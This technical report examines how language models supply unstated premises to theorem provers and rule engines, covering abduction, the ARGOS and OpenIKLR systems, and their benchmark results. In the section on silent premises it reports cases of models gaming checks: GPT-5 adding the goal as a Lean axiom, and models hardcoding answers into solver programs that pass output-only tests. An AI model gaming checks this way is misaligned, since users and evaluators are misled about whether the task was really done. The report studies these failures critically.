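# Tracking the premises a language model supplies to a formal reasoning system

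## Basic concepts: premises, rules, abduction and formal reasoning systems

A formal reasoning system is a computer program that derives conclusions from stated premises by fixed rules of logic. Common kinds include theorem provers, logic solvers and rule engines that run over databases of facts. Mathematicians use them to check proofs, chip designers use them to look for faults in circuits, and hospital software uses simple versions to flag risky drug combinations. These programs guarantee that their conclusions are true if the premises are true, but whoever wrote the premises is responsible for their truth.

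For decades people wrote the premises and rules that formal reasoning systems use. Large language models, programs that produce text after training on huge amounts of it, now do part of that work. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to translate English sentences into logical formulas, then passed the formulas to Prover9, an automated theorem prover. Other systems draw on a language model's general knowledge to fill gaps in what a text states (the next section describes how). Such a system can therefore contain both *given premises*, which come from the source text, a database or a person, and *model-supplied premises*, which a language model added and no given source states.

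### Premises, rules and entailment

A premise is a statement that a formal system takes as a starting point and does not prove. It may be a fact, such as "Socrates is a man", or a rule, such as "if someone is a man, he is mortal". Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if the premises are true, so these two premises together entail "Socrates is mortal". *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) calls an argument valid when its premises entail its conclusion.

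A claim of entailment is false if it has a counterexample, which is a set of values that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating mathematical reasoning into formal language, uses the example of inferring a > c from a > b and b > c, where a, b and c are real numbers. This inference has no counterexample, but if the premise b > c is removed, the values a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3 provide one.

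A valid argument can have a false premise and a false conclusion. "All fish live in trees; a salmon is a fish; so a salmon lives in a tree" is valid, and a solver would accept it. Logicians call a valid argument *sound* if its premises are also true. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that even soundness has limits as a standard, because readers routinely infer more from a sound conclusion than its premises support. When a language model supplies the premises, soundness itself is uncertain, because possibly nobody has checked that the premises are true.

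Many rule engines use only *Horn rules*, which have one or more conditions joined by "and" and a single conclusion. The engine finds every rule whose conditions are all present, adds the conclusions, and repeats until nothing new appears. The result is the *closure* of the starting facts. In a very small example from *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the engine derives q from the fact p and the rule "if p then q", then stops. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so adding a false premise keeps every earlier conclusion and may add new ones.

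### Solvers, proof assistants and knowledge graphs

A solver is a program that decides by fixed logical rules whether a conclusion follows from premises. Given "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet", it confirms "the street is wet". One common type, the SAT solver, searches for a way to make a set of formulas all true at once. According to *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026), answering a query Q usually takes two such searches, one for Q and one for its negation. The two results together determine the answer.

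| Can the premises and "not Q" all be true? | Can the premises and Q all be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Q follows ("true") |
| Yes | No | "not Q" follows ("false") |
| Yes | Yes | Neither follows ("unknown") |
| No | No | The premises contradict one another |

The last row is dangerous if a program runs only one of the searches. From contradictory premises every statement follows, Q included.

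A proof assistant has a different job. It checks a proof that a person or another program has written, and rejects the proof if any step fails. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the statement about a, b and c looks like this:

```
theorem example_one (a b c : ℝ) (h1 : a > b) (h2 : b > c) : a > c
```

The conditions h1 and h2 are *hypotheses*, which appear in the theorem's statement, where a reader can see them. An author can also declare an *axiom*, which Lean then accepts without proof throughout the development. Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, stress that a valid proof may rest on premises that misstate the original text. A formal statement is *faithful* if it has the same meaning as the original text, with no condition added, dropped or changed.

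A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). A rule engine can derive new triples by applying rules to the stored ones. With the rule "if X is the capital of Y, then X lies in Y", the engine adds the triple (Paris, lies in, France).

### Closed worlds, open worlds and the answer "unknown"

No database holds every fact, so a reasoning system needs a policy for missing facts. Under the *closed-world assumption*, a statement that the system cannot derive counts as false. Under the *open-world assumption*, it counts as unknown. For example, if a ward's medication list has no entry for warfarin, a blood thinner, the closed-world assumption implies that the patient does not take it, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown whether the patient does. The closed-world assumption suits records that somebody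 keeps complete, such as a railway timetable, where a 9:40 train that isn't listed doesn't run.

The simplest way to formalize the closed-world assumption is to add the negation of every elementary fact that the database does not entail. The result is always consistent with Horn rules, but it can be inconsistent when the database contains statements with "or". For example, a record that states only "the patient takes aspirin or ibuprofen" entails neither half, so the procedure adds "does not take aspirin" and "does not take ibuprofen", which together contradict the record.

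Ordinary prose leaves a great deal out, and an open-world solver will stop at gaps that a human reader does not even notice. Olausson and colleagues give an example from their error analysis of LINC. The premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read the book *Walden*. Does Harry gain knowledge? Prover9 returned "Uncertain", because no premise states that Harry is a person. In some possible situation Harry is something else, all the premises hold, and he learns nothing. (The formulas in the abbreviated example also lack "*Walden* is a book". The English sentence does state that, so its absence is a loss in translation, where Harry's personhood was never there to translate.)

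Cotnareanu and colleagues take a similar case from a children's reading exercise about the arctic fox. The exercise states that the fox's coat turns white in winter, and the query is whether this is because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. A solver returns "unknown", but a person answers "no" at once because they know, without being told, that white surfaces reflect light.

Gaps like these can greatly reduce accuracy. He and Wang tested GPT-4o on EntailmentBank, a set of questions whose answers take several steps of inference. The model scored 81.8% when it reasoned in ordinary language and 27.4% when it wrote a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. They attribute part of the difficulty to implicit rules that were missing from the program, though trouble translating natural prose also played a role. GPT-4o is now an old model and the exact figures are dated, but a solver still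 cannot use a fact it has no access to, however capable the model that did the translating.

### Abduction and the enthymeme

The premise "Harry is a person" has to come from something other than deduction, which only derives what the existing premises already imply. *Abduction* is inference to a premise that, if true, would explain or prove something. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* discusses his schema, which is roughly that if someone observes a surprising fact, and the fact would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, then there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true.

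Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that Peirce's schema cannot be how new ideas arise. The hypothesis already appears in the second step, so the reasoner must have thought of it before the inference began. The schema gives a reason to take a hypothesis seriously but does not explain where the hypothesis came from. In the systems this report covers, it comes from a language model. *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models (Salimi, Parnian et al., 2026), accordingly splits abduction into two stages, generating candidate hypotheses and selecting among them. It counts the production of missing facts, rules and knowledge-graph relations as generation.

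Abduction is fallible in a way that deduction is not, because a new premise can undo a conclusion that the earlier premises warranted. Wet grass suggests rain, for example, but no longer does once we learn that a sprinkler was running. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) lists this among the characteristics of abduction. A solver, however, does not treat an abduced hypothesis as tentative. It treats the hypothesis like any other premise and gives whatever follows from it the same standing as its other conclusions.

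Cotnareanu and colleagues define the logical version of the problem as one in which the premises P entail neither the query Q nor its negation. The task is to find a set C of commonsense statements such that P and C together entail one of the two. They assume that P and common sense never contradict each other, and show that the answer then does not depend on which commonsense statements C contains. This works only if common sense is a single consistent body of statements. Two people who disagree on whether a tomato is a vegetable can each complete the same problem without contradiction and reach opposite answers. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) starts from this issue and calls it problematic to assume that everybody would agree on what is missing.

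In rhetoric, an *enthymeme* is traditionally an argument with an unstated premise, and this is the sense that matters for solvers. Aristotle's example in *Rhetoric* is that to show Dorieus has won a contest whose prize is a crown, it is enough to say that he won at the Olympic games. Everybody knows that the Olympic prize is a crown, so "the hearer adds it himself". Scholars dispute whether Aristotle meant the missing premise as the defining feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brevity of the Enthymeme* notes that his advice to be brief need not leave an argument logically incomplete, and Walton and Macagno (2009) examine a minority view that an enthymeme is plausible reasoning from a generalization that admits exceptions.

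Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give an example in symbols, where r stands for "the weather report predicts rain" and u for "you should take an umbrella". The conclusion u does not follow from r alone, but it does follow from r and the rule "if r then u". The missing premise here is a rule, whereas in the Harry example it was a fact. The definition in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) puts implicit facts in one set and the implicit conditionals that license the inference in another.

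An argument from any statement r to any statement u becomes valid if we add the premise "if r then u". For example, "The weather report predicts rain, so you should sell your car" becomes valid if we add "if the weather report predicts rain, you should sell your car". So if a supplied premise makes an argument valid, that is very weak evidence that the premise is true.

### A drug-interaction example

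The following example, including its drugs and enzyme, is invented. A hospital program decides whether to warn a doctor about a patient who takes two drugs. Three facts are given, and a language model has supplied three more.

| Label | Fact | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| g1 | The patient takes drug A | Given |
| g2 | The patient takes drug B | Given |
| g3 | Enzyme E breaks down A | Given |
| m1 | B blocks E | Model-supplied |
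| m2 | B slows the excretion of A | Model-supplied |
| m3 | A has a narrow safety margin | Model-supplied |

The program also has three given rules:

- r1: g1, g2, g3 and m1 imply that the patient has a raised level of A.
- r2: g1, g2 and m2 imply that the patient has a raised level of A.
- r3: a raised level of A and m3 imply an alert.

A builds up in the body if B blocks the enzyme that breaks A down or slows A's excretion. The raised level matters when the gap between a useful dose of A and a harmful one is small.

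The engine starts from the six facts. On the first pass, the facts satisfy all the conditions of r1 and r2, and both rules yield the same conclusion, a raised level of A. On the second pass, the raised level and m3 satisfy r3, which yields the alert. A third pass adds nothing, so the closure consists of the six facts, the raised level and the alert. Each step is valid, and anyone who re-ran the derivation by hand would get the same result.

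Without the three facts that the model supplied, none of the three rules applies, because each depends on at least one of those facts. An open-world solver asked about the alert returns "unknown", while a closed-world engine treats the alert as false and raises no warning. The doctor sees an alert only because a language model supplied some of the premises, but the word "alert" does not show this.

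### When a supplied premise is silent

A model-supplied premise is *silent* when the output does not distinguish it from what was given. The letters g and m in the table are labels for the reader. Inside the solver, the facts look more like `breaks_down(E, A)` and `blocks(B, E)`, which don't show whether a fact came from a drug database or a model. If a pharmacist had looked up and entered m1, m2 and m3, the program would run the same steps and display the same alert. Even a printout of the full derivation would list m1 beside g3 in the same format, unless somebody had recorded where each came from. Such a record is called provenance, which a later section covers.

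Suppose m3 is false and A has a wide safety margin. The alert is then a false alarm, even though its proof is valid. Li and colleagues describe the general pattern in CPUNeSy. A model can reach a wrong answer by inventing a step in its own written reasoning, or it can write the same invention into the solver's premises and let the solver derive the answer. The answer is just as wrong and just as convincing in the second case. They observe that existing pipelines admit premises implicitly, so a badly supported premise is tested only by whether the solver still runs.

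In the extreme case, a model includes the conclusion itself among the premises. Kim and colleagues show two Lean proofs for the same problem, one that derives the conclusion and one that adds it as an axiom, and Lean accepts both. In their experiments, GPT-5 sometimes added axioms when it had to prove a statement from a formalization fixed beforehand. They found no systematic gaming when the model wrote the formalization and proof in a single pass.

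Models sometimes do something similar when they write programs for solvers. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 1,791 programs that ran. In 163 of them, the model had worked out some or all of the answer in its preliminary reasoning and carried it over into the program, and 47 of these printed an answer they did not compute. Tests that look only at the output cannot catch this when the answer is right, so all 26 hardcoded programs with a correct answer passed. The practice was uncommon in this sample, where most programs computed the answer afresh.

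Some systems are designed to keep a language model from adding premises silently. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a tool for exploring arguments. A logical engine determines what follows, fixed templates generate the explanations, and whatever a language model contributes is visible as such. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for calculations in theoretical physics that must write down its interpretation of a problem as a list of assumptions before it derives anything. Later steps refer back to the assumptions they rely on. *Solver Agent* concedes that the system may make a choice without identifying it as one, in which case the choice will be missing from the list.

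## How a solver obtains missing premises from a language model

When a solver returns "unknown", several recent systems ask a language model for more premises and run the solver again. Mo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World LLM Logical Reasoning*, state the task formally. Γ stands for the given premises, φ for the conclusion and ⊨ for "entails". At the start, Γ ⊭ φ. The task is to find a set Δ of additional premises such that

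Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ φ

Mo and colleagues want Δ to be as small as possible and to contain only true statements. In their running example, Γ states that a nail is made of iron, and φ states that the nail conducts electricity. A solver cannot derive φ from Γ alone.

### Why the smallest set is not enough

Preferring the fewest premises does not rule out useless answers. The set {φ} always works, because every statement entails itself, and no smaller set can work, because the empty set leaves Γ unchanged. In the nail example, this means adding "the nail conducts electricity" to prove that the nail conducts electricity. A premise that contradicts Γ also works. Adding "the nail is not made of iron" makes the premises contradictory, so they entail everything, including φ.

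Another idea is to look for the logically weakest Δ, which adds as little as possible to Γ. Up to rewording, the only such Δ is the rule "if Γ then φ". If Γ and some Δ together entail φ, then whenever Δ is true, either some statement in Γ is false or φ is true, so the rule is true. Every successful Δ therefore entails the rule, and the rule is itself successful. For the nail, the rule is "if the nail is made of iron, it conducts electricity". Anyone who can judge whether that is true has already answered the original question, so the solver adds nothing.

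The answer that Mo and colleagues give as correct is larger and stronger than either of these. It consists of "iron conducts electricity" and "objects conduct electricity if they are made of conductive material". A person can check both premises without thinking about this nail, and can reuse them for the next one. But because they are more general, they claim more and can be false in more ways.

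Trivial answers occur in practice. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2 for six steps linking a premise to a claim. They always discarded the sixth because it very often just repeated the claim.

Abductive logic avoids the problem by fixing in advance which statements, called *abducibles*, may serve as premises. An answer must consist only of abducibles, be consistent with Γ, and, together with Γ, entail φ. In a diagnosis program, for example, the abducibles might be a list of diseases and φ the observation that the patient has a fever. "The patient has a fever" is not on the list of diseases, so it cannot explain itself. The consistency condition removes diseases that the patient's record rules out.

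However, somebody has to write that list, and the program cannot propose anything outside it. Feng and Hunter note that symbolic methods for completing enthymemes assume a large enough stock of formulas without addressing where it comes from. A language model can supply premises on almost any subject, but letting it write anything removes the protection against trivial answers. Some systems compromise by restricting which premises they consider. LLM-Tres, which Cotnareanu and colleagues use as a baseline, considers only rules that join two propositions from the question. On puzzles about family relations it scored 51–53%, where guessing would score 50%. Those puzzles need rules with two conditions, such as "if A is B's mother and B is C's sister, then A is C's mother", which LLM-Tres cannot produce.

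### ARGOS

Cotnareanu and colleagues designed their own system, ARGOS (published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), to search a much wider space of rules. It relies on the *backbone* of a problem, which is the set of all literals that the premises already imply. A literal is an elementary statement or its negation. Each round runs as follows:

1. A SAT solver checks whether the premises, plus any rules found so far, entail the query or its negation. If they do, ARGOS returns that answer. If not, the solver returns the backbone.
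2. The language model answers the query five times, with written reasoning. ARGOS accepts the majority answer if the model's average confidence in it (counting dissenting votes as zero) passes a cut-off. The cut-off starts at 1 and drops by 0.1 each round.
3. If the vote fails too, ARGOS picks one or two literals from the backbone and asks the model what they imply. This gives a new rule of the form "if L₁ and L₂, then L₃".
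4. The model scores the rule for common sense and for relevance. The first rule with both scores above 0.3 joins the premises, and the next round begins.

L₁ and L₂ are already in the backbone, so a new rule applies immediately and adds L₃ to it. ARGOS first tries the literals that share a person or object with many others, on the assumption that a problem with six facts about John and one about Jane is probably about John.

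Cotnareanu and colleagues illustrate the loop with the previous section's question about whether the arctic fox turns white because white absorbs the sun. In their hypothetical run, the model first supplies the rule that if the fox turns white, it reflects the sun, and then the rule that if it reflects the sun, it does not absorb it. The third rule infers from these facts about the fox that white does not absorb the sun, and the solver answers "false". Each derivation is valid, but the third rule draws a conclusion about a colour from a single animal, and the solver has no check that would reject the same rule if the colour were brown.

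The scores come from the model's probabilities for its next word. For most datasets, ARGOS asks whether the rule seems contradictory and computes

commonsense score = P("No") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

A rule with a score of 0.31 passes, even though the model puts 69% of the weight on "contradictory". The solver then treats the rule as certain, like a given premise. A later section covers systems that carry such a score forward as a probability. The question is also lenient. Cotnareanu and colleagues give the example "Rina is a student, so Rina likes coffee", which is not contradictory but is hardly common knowledge. They reviewed 50 proposed rules by hand and found that the 0.3 cut-off sorted them correctly for common sense 76% of the time and for relevance 91%. They add that the scores are not well calibrated in general, but they consider calibration unnecessary for a cut-off.

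### How well ARGOS performs

The experiments used three small or older open models, because ARGOS needs word probabilities that closed models did not provide. The tests were true-or-false versions of existing datasets with some common knowledge missing. In FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, annotators replaced phrases so that a solver would need at least one new rule, such as "an NBA player is a professional basketball player". The table gives accuracy with Llama 3 8B.

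| Dataset | Solver without added premises | Majority of 20 model answers | ARGOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic problems) | 43% | 71% | 81% |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 50% | 69% | 76% |
| ProntoQA (chains of simple rules) | 50% | 95% | 97% |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 35% | 81% | 83% |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 49% | 96% | 96% |
| QUAIL (reading comprehension) | 53% | 68% | 82% |

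The gains are large on three of the six datasets and small or absent on the other three, where the model alone already did well. On FOLIO, the advantage over voting shrinks from ten points to three with the larger Llama 3 70B, so these results are weak evidence of what today's much stronger models would gain.

Many of the answers in the table come from voting rather than proof. When Cotnareanu and colleagues removed the voting step, accuracy fell from 81% to 59% on FOLIO, but only from 76% to 72% on the more regular CLUTRR. The added rules still help the vote, since the model sees them in its prompt, but an answer reached by voting has no derivation. Removing the scoring step has a smaller effect on FOLIO, where ARGOS still gets 79% if it skips the scores and takes the first rule the model suggests.

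Final accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether the premises are true. Checking the reasoning by hand gives better evidence. Cotnareanu and colleagues did this for correct FOLIO answers and judged the reasoning faithful in 85% of cases for ARGOS and 72% for the model's ordinary written reasoning. When the solver had settled the question, they judged all the added information faithful and useful. But they checked only correct answers, where one would least expect false premises.

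### Does it matter which premises the search finds?

Cotnareanu and colleagues claim that the answer does not depend on which commonsense statements the system finds. Their proof assumes that the premises P do not contradict common sense. Suppose one set of commonsense statements, C₁, leads from P to Q, and another, C₂, leads from P to "not Q". Then P, C₁ and C₂ together entail both Q and "not Q". Since C₁ and C₂ both belong to common sense, P contradicts common sense, which violates the assumption.

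The proof is correct, but its assumption is strong even for one person's common sense, because ordinary generalizations often contradict one another when a solver treats them as rules without exceptions. Suppose the only premise is that Tux is a penguin, and the query is whether Tux can fly. "Penguins are birds" and "birds can fly" imply that Tux can fly, while "penguins cannot fly" implies that Tux can't. Most people would accept all three sentences in conversation. ARGOS stops as soon as the solver reaches a conclusion, so the answer depends on which rules the model suggests first, and the run ends before the conflict can appear.

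Cotnareanu and colleagues themselves list problems for which the assumption is false. In one, the premises state that no cats are dogs and that Fido is either a Bengal tiger or a cat, and the query is whether Fido is a husky. When asked about Fido with no context, the model answers that he is a dog. ARGOS allows rules with no conditions, so it could add "Fido is a dog" as a fact. The premises would then contradict each other and so entail both that Fido is a husky and that he is not.

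The claim holds up well in the one domain where it is easy to test. The rules of CLUTRR are known in full, so Cotnareanu and colleagues added them all and found that no rule from ARGOS changed the logical answer. In 65% of the problems, ARGOS also introduced at least one new proposition that the full proof needs. However, family relations are an unusually favourable case because rules such as "a mother's mother is a grandmother" have no exceptions. Very few of the rules a model could supply about students, drugs or birds hold without exception.

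### OpenIKLR

Mo and colleagues presented OpenIKLR at ICML in 2026. Unlike ARGOS, which reasons forward from what the premises imply, OpenIKLR works toward a particular conclusion, φ. It translates the problem into first-order logic and passes it to Prover9. If Prover9 cannot prove φ, a language model receives the failed proof attempt and writes one to four new premises that should make φ provable. If Prover9 can then prove φ, a language model checks whether each new premise is true in the real world. If they all pass, OpenIKLR answers "true". Otherwise it starts another round, up to four in total.

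For the nail, the model first adds "iron can conduct electricity". Prover9 still fails, because no premise connects what iron does to what iron objects do. In the next round the model keeps that premise and adds a rule:

```
∀x ∀y (MadeOf(x, y) ∧ Conduct(y) → Conduct(x))
```

Now the proof goes through. The fact checker accepts both premises and OpenIKLR answers "true".

The solver and the fact checker apply different standards to this rule. Mo and colleagues instruct the checker to count a statement as true if people generally accept it as plausible, even if it has exceptions. In the solver, "∀x ∀y" means "for every object and every material, without exception". An iron pan with an enamel coating is therefore a counterexample to the formula, even though it is a reasonable exception to the English sentence. The checker's instructions reject universal claims that are clearly false in general,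 but a rule that is usually right can pass the check and then be used to prove something false about an unusual case.

To test OpenIKLR, Mo and colleagues took two logic datasets, FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval, and hid premises that GPT-4.1 had classified as common knowledge. In the hardest versions, 90% of the problems are missing premises. On that version of Multi-LogiEval, OpenIKLR scored 68.53% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The same model scored 50.64% with ordinary written reasoning, and LINC, which translates the text and adds no premises, scored 20.74%. On the FOLIO version, OpenIKLR scored 90.81%, against 83.36% for written reasoning. The gains with the same model on two legal benchmarks were smaller, about six and two points.

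Removing parts of the system one at a time shows what each contributes to the 68.53%:

| Version of OpenIKLR | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | 50.64% |
| Translation and solver, no new premises | 51.78% |
| Everything except the solver's check | 59.04% |
| Everything except the fact checker | 64.27% |
| Full system | 68.53% |

A solver alone adds about one point, which fits the argument that translation helps little when premises are missing. The new premises account for most of the remaining gain. In a manual review, Mo and colleagues traced 78.54% of the failures to the translation into logic, which the next section covers.

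### The effect of asking for few premises

Mo and colleagues also compared prompts with and without a request for a minimal set of premises. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on Multi-LogiEval, the request cut the average number of premises from 6.18 to 1.78 and raised accuracy from 64.52% to 68.53%. With GPT-5, it cut the average from 8.98 to 1.66 and raised accuracy by about six percentage points.

They support this with a result from statistical learning theory, a so-called PAC-Bayes bound:

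true error ≤ observed error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

Here Q is the distribution of premise sets that the model produces, P is a distribution fixed in advance, n is the number of example problems, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q departs from P. Mo and colleagues choose P so that the probability of a set falls exponentially with its size, so producing long lists increases KL(Q‖P) and loosens the bound. A different P would favour different sets. The theorem is therefore no evidence that short lists are truer, and it gives no reason to reject {φ}, which has only one member.

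The effect on the premises' factual accuracy was mixed. On Multi-LogiEval it barely changed, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 it was about 99% either way. On FOLIO it often fell. With Qwen3-235B on the 90% version, it dropped from 97.65% to 81.01% as the average number of premises went from 11.24 to 1.78. If these percentages are shares of premises, the expected number of false premises per problem rose slightly, from about 0.26 to 0.34, even though the lists were about one-sixth as long. One plausible reason is that a long list includes many premises that are unlikely to be false, whereas one or two premises that must supply everything missing have to make stronger claims. Answer accuracy still rose by almost nine percentage points in the same comparison.

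### Who decides whether a premise is true

In OpenIKLR, a language model writes the premises and a language model checks them. Mo and colleagues do not say whether a human or a machine judged the premises for the factual-accuracy figures above. Human annotators did confirm which of the datasets' original premises count as common knowledge, with agreement above 90%, but the datasets' creators wrote those premises, and the models had to replace them. If the writer and the checker share a false belief, the premise passes, so a figure such as 99% is best read as agreement between models until somebody checks a sample independently.

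In the first round, the fact checker rejected 79.95% of the completions that had made φ provable. It rejected 68.07% in the second round, 51.76% in the third and 44.11% in the fourth. So when a model has to produce premises that prove a given conclusion, its first successful attempt usually includes a premise that a model judges false when asked separately. This is strong evidence that a completed proof does not reliably indicate that its premises are true.

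The falling rate is harder to interpret. The model may be improving its premises, since it is told after each rejection to replace the false ones. It may also be finding false premises that the checker misses, since it is still told to produce a successful proof. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a false premise will pass. If a checker wrongly passes a false premise one time in ten, four independent attempts give it about a 34% chance of passing at least one.

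### Searching for only one answer

OpenIKLR prompts the model only for premises that prove φ, not for premises that prove "not φ". It can answer "false" in only two ways. It does so if Prover9 succeeded in more than half of the rounds but the fact checker rejected the premises every time. In the remaining cases, it uses the answer from the model's ordinary written reasoning, which may be "true" or "false".

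The published OpenIKLR algorithm searches for new premises whenever Prover9 returns anything but "true", even when Prover9 has shown that the given premises Γ refute φ. Only premises that contradict Γ can then make φ provable. Abductive logic would exclude them because it requires new premises to be consistent with Γ. In OpenIKLR, the main obstacle to adding them is the fact checker, which is instructed to judge each new premise independently.

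To check whether this biases the answers, we can use the accuracy, recall and F1 (which combines recall with precision) that Mo and colleagues report to work out the errors on true and false conclusions separately. The calculation assumes that recall means the share of true conclusions that the system called true. All rows use the versions in which 90% of the problems are incomplete, and each cell compares written reasoning with OpenIKLR.

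| Model and dataset | True conclusions rejected | False conclusions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Multi-LogiEval | 57% → 31% | 13% → 35% |
| GPT-5, Multi-LogiEval | 55% → 28% | 11% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, FOLIO | 23% → 6% | 9% → 13% |

OpenIKLR accepts many more true conclusions but also more false ones. With GPT-5 on Multi-LogiEval, it accepts more than half of the false conclusions. This is hard to see from overall accuracy because about 82% of the conclusions in that test set are true. A program that always answered "true" would score well above the 68.53% of OpenIKLR with DeepSeek-V3.2. On FOLIO, where about 55% of the conclusions are true, the gain is more convincing and the increase in accepted false conclusions is smaller.

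These figures are consistent with the suspected bias but do not prove that the one-sided search causes it. Written reasoning rejects too many true conclusions, and any method that corrects this might also accept some false ones. A direct test would run the same loop on φ and on "not φ" and compare the results. If the model could find premises for both that passed the fact check, the solver should answer "unknown".

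In their August 2026 paper, Feng and Hunter gave a language model a premise and a claim, told it whether the premise supports or contradicts the claim, and had it write steps linking the two. For the premise that landfills smell and the claim that they are a bad way to handle rubbish, its steps went from odour through harmful gases and air pollution to inadequate waste management. With four such steps, their solver recovered the stated relation in 55.5% of cases, up from 42.6% without any. Because the model knew which relation it had to produce, this measures how well it can write steps that lead to a given result. Such steps are useful for reconstructing what a writer meant, but they are poor evidence that the writer was right.

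ARGOS is less prone to this problem because its prompts for writing and scoring rules contain the premises but not the query, so the prompts don't direct the model toward a particular conclusion. This also makes the search less focused, and many of the rules may be irrelevant.

### Three other ways to use the model

The earlier Feng and Hunter pipeline, from March 2026, has the model write one to three linking steps between a premise and a claim, then converts everything to propositional logic for a SAT solver. Since different sentences rarely use identical words, the pipeline treats two elementary statements as the same if their numerical representations are similar enough. "A tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" have a similarity of 0.85, above the cut-off of 0.6, so the pipeline represents both with a single symbol. This in effect adds the premise that the two statements are equivalent.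 Walking implies moving, but the solver can now also infer walking from moving.

On a dataset of arguments from online debates, the pipeline recognized 27.6% of valid links with no added premise, 29.2% with the missing premise that the dataset gives as correct, and 56.0% with three steps from the model. The higher rate does not show that the model's steps are better reasons, because they are written to suit the claim, which makes a proof more likely. The evaluation also used fixed candidate premises, so it did not test premises that the model generates freely.

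*LLM-Based Typed Hyperresolution for Commonsense Reasoning with Knowledge Bases* (Toroghi, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model within individual steps of a proof. The method extends resolution, a standard rule that combines "A or B" with "not B or C" to give "A or C". Normally B must be the same symbol in both statements, but here it can be two different phrases if a language model judges that one entails the other. A recipe that "packs some heat" can then satisfy a rule about "spicy" food, although no premise connects the two. "Typed" refers to checks that stop the system from matching, say, a small vehicle with a rule about small animals, and "hyperresolution" means that it takes several steps at once. This lets the method handle databases with tens of thousands of rules.

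The missing premise, "whatever packs some heat is spicy", never appears in the list of premises, so a reader has to look at the proof step where the model made the match. Toroghi and colleagues let a person correct a wrong match by adding a repair axiom, which overrides the model from then on. In their example, the model scored "souvlaki" implying "Mediterranean" too low and "cuttlefish" implying "fish" too high. A repair axiom can require the first match or forbid the second.

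Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, add no premises. They instead use a language model as the interpretation, the part of a logic that assigns truth values to elementary statements. When the reasoner needs the truth value of an elementary statement, it asks the model separately whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The pair of answers serves as the truth value. In their example, the model could neither verify nor refute "America was discovered in 1492", because the statement fits the history of European exploration but leaves out the people who were already there.

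A model may also answer that it can both verify and refute a statement. Allen and colleagues therefore use a *paraconsistent* logic, in which such a contradiction does not entail unrelated statements. They also store each answer so that it cannot change during a proof. The two-question design has the symmetry that OpenIKLR lacks, but only for elementary statements, not for rules.

Allen and colleagues prove that their reasoning remains sound and complete with a language model in this role. The theorem holds because any assignment of truth values, even a badly mistaken one, is a legitimate interpretation in logic. It therefore guarantees the steps from the model's answers to the conclusion, but the answers can still be wrong.

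### How well current models find explanations

All of these systems depend on how good language models are at abduction. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence, with tests of eight models on 27 datasets. The models include GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash but none of the newest flagships, so the scores probably understate what the best systems can do.

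Models were much better at choosing an explanation than at producing one. On ART, a set of short stories with a gap in the middle, they picked the right explanation 84.5% of the time on average and generated an acceptable one 38.2% of the time. On e-CARE, which concerns everyday causes, the figures were 82.8% and 47.5%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A model can guess correctly when it is given the options. Generated explanations were judged by another model, which compared each with one reference answer and may have penalized good explanations that differed from it. Salimi and colleagues did not systematically measure how reliable that judge is.

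The gap gives some support to designs that generate many premises and then filter them. But the filters in ARGOS and OpenIKLR judge each premise by itself, which is harder than choosing the best of several explanations.

ProofWriter comes closest to the task in this section. The model must supply a missing fact that would make a statement provable from a set of rules, and a program checks the answer exactly. With written reasoning, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 44.0% and GPT-5.6-Luna 40.0%. The low scores matter less for systems that include a solver, because the solver would reject every wrong answer and the model could try again. But the solver's check is enough on ProofWriter because the rules are invented, so no answer can be false about the real world.

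Trying again also requires the model to give up its first idea. In a test by Salimi and colleagues, models had to name the group behind a cyberattack as evidence arrived over four to six turns. They named the same group at every turn in 78.5% of 400 episodes, and moved from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only seven. The test ran with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or at its minimum, which may have made them less likely to change their answers than they would be in normal use. OpenIKLR shows the model its failed premises and requires different ones. ARGOS, by contrast, keeps every rule that passes the 0.3 cut-off among the premises for the rest of the run.

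## Premises added or dropped when text is translated into formal language

Language models now do much of the translation of texts into formal language, which researchers call *autoformalization*. A model can supply a premise this way even when nobody asked it for one, because a mistranslated condition changes the solver's premises just as an invented fact does. Most of the OpenIKLR failures that its designers inspected began in translation.

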